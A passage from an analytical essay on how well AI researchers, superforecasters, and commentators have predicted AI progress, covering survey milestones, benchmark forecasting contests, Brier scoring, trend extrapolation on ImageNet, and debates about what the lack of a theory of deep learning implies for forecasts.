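Chollet was right about the standard speech test, where the best error rates on Switchboard and CallHome fell by half a percentage point or less between 2017 and 2021. The best top-1 error on ImageNet fell sharply, from about 17% in 2018 to under 10% in 2021, although some of that reduction came from learning the labellers' habits. He was wrong about harder material, since by 2021 the best networks had overtaken people on most of the unusual images in the Tübingen tests.

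Part of the problem is that "diminishing returns" can describe steady progress. If error follows a power law, each halving of error takes more resources than the last, so returns diminish from the beginning, but progress can still be steady as long as budgets grow.

Marcus also quotes a bolder 2016 forecast by Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of deep learning. Ng said that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it then or in the near future. This holds up fairly well for naming a single object or matching two faces. Multimodal models still do badly at counting and tracing lines, but these tasks often take people longer than a second, so they don't count against the rule. However, GPT-6 Astra misread "cirto" as "grito", which suggests that models are still unreliable at some quick tasks.

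These forecasters saw much the same results and erred in both directions. JASON, on cars, and Hinton, on radiologists, underestimated how long it would take to get from a high score on a narrow task to a finished product or the replacement of a job. JASON and Constantin judged general ability by the narrow systems of 2017, and so underestimated what the same methods would do once developers applied them to text at a much larger scale.

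### The 2016 survey of researchers

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. In May and June 2016, 352 researchers responded, or 21% of those invited. A random subgroup of at least 24 people answered each question. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

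Levermore (2023) checked all 32 milestones against public results up to February 2023. Five concern images or sound. The table gives the median number of years from 2016 until respondents expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone being met.

| Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% | Met by February 2023, according to Levermore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group pictures of unfamiliar kinds of object | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 | Yes |
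| Recognise a new object after seeing one picture | 4.5 | 8 | 20 | No |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person | 5 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Show a filmed scene from a very different angle | 5 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Read a text aloud so that an expert cannot tell it from a voice actor | 5 | 10 | 15 | No |

Speech transcription and the new camera angle arrived at least three years before the dates by which respondents gave them an even chance. When Grace and colleagues combined these answers with answers to a differently worded question, the even-chance forecasts became 7.8 years for speech and 11.6 years for the camera angle, so the forecasts were between one and five years too late. The two milestones not met by 2023 had even-chance dates still in the future, so those forecasts do not count as mistakes.

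Levermore's "yes" for speech is debatable, because how well Whisper did against human listeners in noise depended on the language and on who was listening. The milestone is set at the level of a typical human, so "yes" is reasonable for English but less certain for other languages.

To score probabilities, forecasters often use the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Levermore calculated a score of 0.21 across all 32 milestones. The researchers had expected about 9 to be met by then, and he counted 10. Their score would have been worse if they had given dates 1.5 times later or 1.5 times sooner.

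Forecasts for the five milestones in the table scored worse. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the researchers had been asked about, which gives the five a score of 0.38, worse than answering 50% every time. Without the rounding, they would still score about 0.33. The forecasts therefore erred in both directions despite their good overall average. Progress came sooner than researchers expected on image and sound tasks, writing and coding, and later on games and robotics. For example, they gave folding laundry an even chance of being achieved within 5.5 years, and it was not.

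The respondents' largest error may be in mathematics. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of matching the best human entrants in the Putnam, a hard contest for university students, within 33.8 years, or by about 2050. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, so 2050 now looks decades too late. On driving, the respondents' forecast looks better than JASON's, since they did not expect AI to outperform truck drivers until 2027.

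The answers about the distant future deserve much less trust. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. Others answered a logically similar question about automating every occupation, and their combined answer was 122 years. On the question about tasks, researchers who had studied in Asia expected 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected 74. Answers that can shift by decades with the wording of the question or the region of the respondent's university reflect little knowledge of the date.

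*Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz 2022) reports that a follow-up in late 2019 produced a similar long-range date, with an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The dates for several near-term milestones had moved earlier. Researchers had noticed that AI systems could do particular tasks sooner than expected, but apparently did not think this brought general ability much closer.

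### Benchmark forecasts with prizes

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, and his research group set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams in many subjects. The other two test perception. In Something Something v2, a model must identify what is happening in short videos, and in the adversarial version of CIFAR-10, it must correctly label small pictures that an attacker has altered.

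| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The forecasters' 90% intervals contained both perception results but neither exam result. On MATH, the forecasters had expected a gain of about 6 points in the first year, but the actual gain was 43. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and even that forecast had surprised Steinhardt, who thought it too optimistic.

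Perception was probably easier to forecast because the benchmarks were older and their trends steadier. MATH was new, few teams had tried it, and the best score was 6.9%, so one good idea could raise the score a lot. Google's language model Minerva raised it that much, and Google happened to publish the result on the day the forecasts closed. If the forecasts had closed a day earlier, the record would have been about 7%, and the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

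Weak incentives and limits on what people could enter may explain only part of the forecasters' errors. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes over four years, or about $20 per forecaster per question, and the website limited how wide an interval people could enter. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score without such limits. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

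Some forecasts for the next year were more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his forecasts for June 2023, with his reasoning. Both results fell near the middle of his distributions, MATH at the 41st percentile and MMLU at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. On Hypermind, the MMLU forecast was again far too low. Forecasters who had seen one surprise and who listed the specific ways a score could improve evidently made better forecasts, but with only two questions, luck could explain much of the difference.

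### The Forecasting Research Institute's results

The largest comparison of experts with skilled forecasters comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 people spent several months forecasting long-term risks and nearer events and trying to persuade each other. Some were experts, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record on many kinds of questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have known outcomes, on subjects from renewable energy to AI benchmarks. The institute's full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

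Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of questions about long texts. In the first round, superforecasters saw only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, but the record had already reached 69.6% by June 2023. Most of them had not taken Minerva into account. The experts did better, perhaps only because they had heard of Minerva, and their median forecast was 80% by the final round.

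In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* again describes the median benchmark forecasts as low, and suggests, based on recent results, that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But the panel disagreed widely. On a set of very hard programming problems, a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030.

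One of the panel's forecasts can soon be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports forecasts of the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The length was 1.5 hours at the time of the survey. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The three groups gave AI an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, 2028 and 2037, respectively.

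Forecasts of benchmark scores are sometimes too high. In December 2024 a blogger at Planned Obsolescence registered forecasts for the end of 2025, and later judged them somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on AI companies' revenue. Some forecasters may have overcorrected after several years of surprises.

### Gaps in the record

Few questions have resolved, and they are not all independent. Of the ten milestones that Levermore counted as met, five involve answering questions, explaining or writing code, and progress in language models helped with most of them. A forecaster who missed that progress would have been wrong about several milestones at once. Researchers had given only eight of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being met by the time he scored them, which is far too few to tell whether events that researchers call 50% likely happen half the time.

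Wording also affects how forecasts are graded. Levermore shortens the milestone about camera angles to "generate video from a photograph", which is a different task. He estimated that between 7 and 15 milestones had been met. Rethink Priorities, the research group he worked for, notes that changing his mind about only two of them moved the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. Brundage, an AI policy researcher who graded his own forecasts, had predicted with 60% confidence that deep learning would bring progress in the computer game StarCraft. He marked this false because he had specified a top-three finish in a yearly competition and the relevant program came fourth, but he conceded that a looser reading would make it true.

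Forecasts without probabilities are even harder to judge. The State of AI Report, a yearly review, has published grades for 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A 48% hit rate would be impressive if the events were unlikely and poor if they were nearly certain, but the count doesn't show how likely they were.

People tend to remember the most striking forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016) traced several famous early AI predictions to their sources. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained other plain errors. Herbert Simon, another pioneer, did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but he added that people would keep an advantage in jobs that involve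 rough surroundings or personal contact.

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a more balanced picture of forecasts from that era. Asked when computers would reach adult human intelligence, about 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. By most definitions, the first two groups were too early. The largest group was not, but its forecasts are rarely quoted. Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a widely used collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, and the people one interviewer had contacted. The popular belief that AI experts are always too optimistic relies heavily on such a sample.

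The same selection continues today. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of that year's forecasts, includes a warning from the physicist Anthony Aguirre that humanity had "about a year or two left" to decide whether to replace itself with machines. The warning is memorable, but no event could show that the time had run out. A dull forecast, such as 73.0% on a video benchmark by next June, is more useful for judging how well people can predict AI, but far fewer people make forecasts like that.

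## What missing theory implies for a forecast

A forecaster extending a trend has to decide what kind of curve it follows. A theory of deep learning could settle that choice. Without one, several curves can fit the same results but give very different dates for reaching a given level of performance, as AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest illustrates.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates how far ahead of schedule AlexNet was. The winning top-5 error had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet's was 16.4%. To turn that drop into years, one has to assume that some quantity had been changing at a steady rate. It could be the error itself, its logarithm (so that the error shrinks by the same percentage each year) or its reciprocal, 1/error. In each case:

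years ahead = (change from 2011 to 2012) / (change from 2010 to 2011) − 1

The formula subtracts one because a year had passed anyway.

| Quantity assumed to change steadily | Change, 2010 to 2011 | Change, 2011 to 2012 | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of the error | 0.089 | 0.453 | 4.1 |
| 1/error | 0.330 | 2.222 | 5.7 |

AI Impacts rounds these to 3, 4 and 6 years. It prefers the logarithm or the reciprocal, since lowering an error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than lowering it from 2% to 1%. That is a good reason to reject the straight line, but it doesn't help choose between the other two.

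A trend based on two contests is also sensitive to small changes in either result. The contest's results page, ImageNet (2012), lists four versions of the second-placed team's system, with errors from 26.2% to 27.0%, so small design choices could move a result by almost a point. If the 2011 winner's error had been one point higher, the same formula would have put AlexNet about 6, 9 or 12 years ahead.

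The problem remains even with a third contest. The winning error rate was 16.4% in 2012, 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. The next table extends three curves from the 2012 and 2014 results.

| Curve | 2015 | 2016 | Error reaches 1% in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.9% | below zero | 2015 |
| Constant ratio (each error is 64% of the last) | 4.3% | 2.7% | 2018 |
| Steady growth of 1/error | 5.2% | 4.2% | 2033 |
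| Actual winner | 3.6% | 3.0% | not by 2017, the last contest |

The 2016 figure comes from that year's ImageNet competition, which Trimps-Soushen won. The constant-ratio forecast was closest in both years, and a forecaster could have had a reason to choose it. If error follows a power law in training computation, and computation grows by the same factor each year, error shrinks by the same ratio each year. But in 2014 nobody had measured such a law for ImageNet, and much of the improvement came from better network designs, which a scaling law does not cover.

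However, knowing the right curve would not have been enough to predict AlexNet. The three curves, extended from 2011 to 2012, give errors of 23.4%, 23.6% and 23.8%, all about 7 points too high. A forecaster would also have needed to know what a large convolutional network could do, and the record of hand-designed systems contained no information about that.

People who agree that the theory is missing still disagree about what this means for forecasts of general AI.

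### Discounting the experts

*AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the years after GPT-3 appeared, argues for giving AI researchers' forecasts less weight. Much of the case for human-level AI within decades rests on those forecasts. But researchers choose their designs largely by experiment, and they have no theory of deep learning as precise as physicists' theories of electrons. Their forecasts therefore can't come from a deep understanding of how networks learn. They probably come from watching the field's rapid progress, so they may not be much better than a layperson's.

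The description of how researchers work is accurate, but the assumption that a forecaster must understand the algorithm to know more than a layperson is weak. One commenter pointed out that human-level AI also needs cheap chips, fast connections between chips, software for running very large jobs, and companies willing to spend millions on a single training run. All of these had improved greatly since the 1950s, and researchers can track this progress without a theory of learning.

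The writer agreed about the equipment, but replied that nobody could tell whether the field had covered 5%, 0.5% or 0.05% of the distance to general intelligence. Even if the distance were known, a forecast would depend more on whether progress was assumed to be steady or accelerating than on the percentage covered. If researchers had covered 5% in 70 years, the rest would take another 1,330 years at a steady pace, but only about 43 if the distance covered doubled every ten years. Starting from 0.05%, the same doubling would take about 110 years.

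There are better reasons to distrust experts' long-range dates. Another commenter suggested checking whether experts have a good record, give consistent answers, and beat practiced amateur forecasters. The researchers surveyed in 2016 did reasonably well on near-term milestones overall, but their long-range dates changed by decades with the wording of the question. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. These findings would justify giving the long-range dates less weight even if deep learning had a complete theory.

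### A wider range in both directions

A third commenter replied that the doubt also applies to people who expect deep learning to stall because it lacks a necessary ingredient. They too are making a claim about what networks can learn, and without a theory they have no better support than the experts. The reasonable response is therefore to become less confident about every date, including the late ones. The forum post's writer had not done this. They thought general AI was less likely than not to arrive within 50 years, because it had not happened yet and current methods did not seem to lead there, but conceded that this was a very weak justification.

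A wider range makes early dates more likely as well as late ones. Suppose a forecaster gives an even chance of human-level AI within 30 years and an 80% chance that it will take between 10 and 90 years. If the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, there is about a 2% chance that it takes less than 5 years, and the same chance that it takes more than 180. If the forecaster keeps the midpoint at 30 years but widens the 80% range to between about 3 and 270 years, both chances rise to about 15%.

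One commenter went further and denied that the missing theory is strong evidence against the experts. The argument relies on the rule that your current confidence must equal the average of the confidence you would have after each possible discovery, weighted by how likely each discovery is. Suppose you trust the experts' forecast at 50% and think there is a 20% chance that they have a good theory. If learning that they have none would lower your trust to 45%, learning that they have one must raise it to 70%, because 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 70 = 50. But experts on symbolic AI, who wrote their programs' rules by hand, understood those programs well, and it would have been a mistake to trust their timelines. If their understanding did not make their forecasts more trustworthy, the lack of a theory today should not lower trust in current forecasts by much.

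The rule is correct, but the historical example is weak. Symbolic AI researchers could explain why a program worked on the problems they gave it, but they had no theory of how far the approach would extend to harder ones. We can therefore learn little from their failures about a theory that does predict performance. The failures people remember are also a biased sample. In a 1972 survey, the largest group of computer scientists expected machines to take more than 50 years to reach adult human intelligence.

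A more practical difficulty is deciding how much to widen the range. It is hard to see which decision a forecast of anything from 3 to 270 years could change. Not knowing the mechanism also affects some forecasts much more than others. Nobody could explain why networks got better at recognising actions in videos, yet the Hypermind forecasters predicted progress well on the video benchmark and badly on MATH. The steadiness of past progress on a benchmark was probably a better guide to the right width for the interval than the state of the theory.

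### Regularities without a theory

Inventors have often built useful machines before anyone could explain them. Simon and colleagues cite steam engines, which helped motivate thermodynamics, and aeroplanes, which engineers developed by trial and error ahead of aerodynamic theory. They argue from these examples that a theory of deep learning is worth looking for, since the theory of flight later improved aircraft and explained how birds fly.

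Builders of steam engines could measure how much coal an engine burned to pump a given amount of water, and mine owners could plan around that figure. Deep learning has comparable regularities, including scaling laws and the growth of computation per dollar. If they are stable, a forecaster can extend them without knowing why they hold. Moravec's forecast of the price of computing shows that this reasoning is sound for quantities with a long record.

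The trouble is that a measured regularity gives no warning of where it will stop. Steam engines illustrate this as well. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that the best possible efficiency of a heat engine depends only on its hottest and coldest temperatures. In modern form:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature / hot temperature)

With steam at 100°C (373 K) and a cold side at 20°C (293 K), no engine can turn more than about 21% of the heat into work. With steam at 400°C (673 K), the limit is about 56%. Someone in 1800 who extended the trend in engine efficiency could not have known that there was a limit, or that hotter steam would raise it.

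Deep learning has no equivalent of Carnot's formula for the maximum efficiency of a heat engine, so forecasters can only estimate a scaling law's floor from the curve itself. They also can't use the curve to foresee a new design such as the transformer. Even a regular trend can measure something other than what the forecaster wants to know. Moravec, for example, had a trend in the price of computing but wanted to know what machines would be able to do.

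### Easy tasks or powerful networks

Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks people have drawn the wrong conclusion from deep learning's successes. In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017), he distinguishes two ways to find a dog and a hat in a photograph. A programmer can give a machine knowledge about dogs and hats and have it reason with that knowledge, or can fit a mathematical function from pixels to labels, much as students fit a curve to measurements in a physics class. Neural networks use the second method.

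Researchers had known for decades that a large enough network can represent any function from inputs to outputs. On one view, they have now discovered that some tasks that seem to need understanding have functions simple enough to fit inside a practical network, and that people have enough data and computing power to find them. If so, the successes are evidence about these tasks more than about networks, and they give little reason to expect success on tasks whose functions may be far more complicated.

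He adds that the standards had dropped. Early researchers in machine translation asked how far a system was from perfect, because governments wanted to use it for intelligence work, where an error could cause a political crisis. By 2017 most people used translation to get the gist of a web page, and were happy with anything much better than nothing. He thought the tasks that networks had mastered barely matched what many animals can do, since dogs recognise spoken commands and cats navigate better than self-driving cars.

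The experiment with random labels supports the claim about tasks. The same network that recognised new photographs well after training on true labels did no better than guessing after training on random ones. Its success must therefore depend on regularities in photographs as well as on the network.

But later results went against the conclusion about other tasks. Darwiche doubted that deep learning could do as well as a competent middle-school pupil on the Allen AI Science Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In 2019 the Allen Institute for AI, which had set the challenge, reported that its program Aristo correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on New York's eighth-grade science exam, and that much of the improvement came from neural language models. Networks trained with back-propagation on GPUs then spread to contest mathematics,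 where models reached gold-medal level in 2025, and to programming tasks that take a human expert more than an hour.

The thesis is useless for forecasting if language, mathematics and programming are judged easy only after networks succeed at them, because any success would then confirm it. These tasks may in fact be easy in the relevant sense, but to predict which tasks networks will master next, forecasters would have to measure how complicated a task's function is before any network has learned it. He called for a theory that would make this possible, and nobody has produced one for tasks of practical interest.

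The weaknesses of current models are better evidence for his view. If success depended only on the power of the network, a model that is excellent at mathematics should also do well on simple perception tasks. Yet in the comparison by Rasheed and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra led people by about 14 points on mathematics problems with pictures and trailed them by about 22 on visual recognition. Different tasks evidently make very different demands on the same model. But the order is nearly the reverse of what he expected, since the model's largest lead is in something no animal can do.

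His distinction between functions and reasoning has also become harder to apply. When people objected that no animal plays Go, he answered that AlphaGo, which beat a world champion in 2016, was not just a neural network, because it also used decades-old search techniques. Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* notes that AlphaGo used some hand-designed features and that its makers had not trained it as a single system. Today's models do more than evaluate one function once, since they can write out intermediate steps and run programs, which helped Claude Fable 5 a great deal on the ActiveVision test. He may have been right that fitted functions alone would not be enough, but wrong about how quickly developers would build on them.

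The most serious objection for a forecaster comes from the computer scientist Michael Wellman, who told Darwiche that if deep learning's success was a surprise, then AI can advance suddenly, and people should be prepared for that. Darwiche reports this in a footnote to his draft.

### Surprise without a model

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, made a longer version of Wellman's point a few months later in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argues that major inventions usually seem far away until shortly before they arrive, even to the people who make them. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but three years later he oversaw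 the first one.

Yudkowsky argues that people judge how far away an advance is by how hard the problem feels. But to someone who doesn't know how to build a thing, it feels about as hard when the missing idea is two years away as when it is fifty. The timing also depends on what the best-informed people know, and most experts are not among them. Tools also improve, so a researcher who finds today's work exhausting can easily overestimate how hard the same work will be in a decade. When Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how old a neural-network result had to be before one graduate could reproduce it in a week, the most common answer was five years.

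He tested this at a conference where most members of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that general AI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident could not be done within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively named a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them and a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, the program has to work out that "it" means the trophy. The best programs then scored 50 to 60%.

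Yudkowsky concludes that the panel was expressing an attitude, with no model of progress behind it. He argues that if they could rule out general AI for decades, they should have been able to name many lesser things that AI could not do in the next two years. This is a fair test of any confident forecast, including a forecast that AI is near. The Winograd forecast held up for its two years, but language models passed 90% on the Winograd schemas in 2019, soon after it expired.

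He also cites the 2016 survey, with its gap of decades between the dates for automating all tasks and all occupations, as an example of what happens when people estimate something they cannot estimate. A commenter offered a milder explanation, that the people asked about all occupations had first given dates for several individual ones and may have pushed the last date back so that it came after the others. The gap would then be partly an effect of the questionnaire, but a date that moves so far for that reason is still not very reliable.

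The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. A student alone reacted 75% of the time, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. A fire alarm works because everyone hears it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expects no such signal for general AI, because people will always be able to argue about what a new result means. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, for instance, researchers learned mostly that a machine could play chess without general methods. He thought AlphaGo was better evidence of progress because its methods were more general, but admitted that others could dispute this.

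Yudkowsky's evidence has a selection problem, because Wright and Fermi are memorable for speaking soon before the inventions came. He acknowledges that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years, but two striking cases cannot show how often each happens. They also cannot show how often people expect a breakthrough that does not come, as JASON did with self-driving cars.

The claim that nobody foresaw the recent progress is also too strong. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander jokes that nobody predicted the AI revolution "except for the 352 experts who were asked", meaning the researchers in the 2016 survey. Those researchers' mixed record on individual milestones only partly supports him. Even careful forecasters can struggle to predict a year ahead. After scoring his predictions for 2017, Brundage trusted both his own and other people's short-term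 forecasts a little less.

Go gives mixed evidence on how well AI progress can be forecast. In 2015 Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, predicted that Go programs would become superhuman within five years. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted that they would overtake people in four years, which was only one year too early. But progress then slowed, and if he had redone the calculation in 2015 with newer data, he would probably have predicted a later date and been less accurate.
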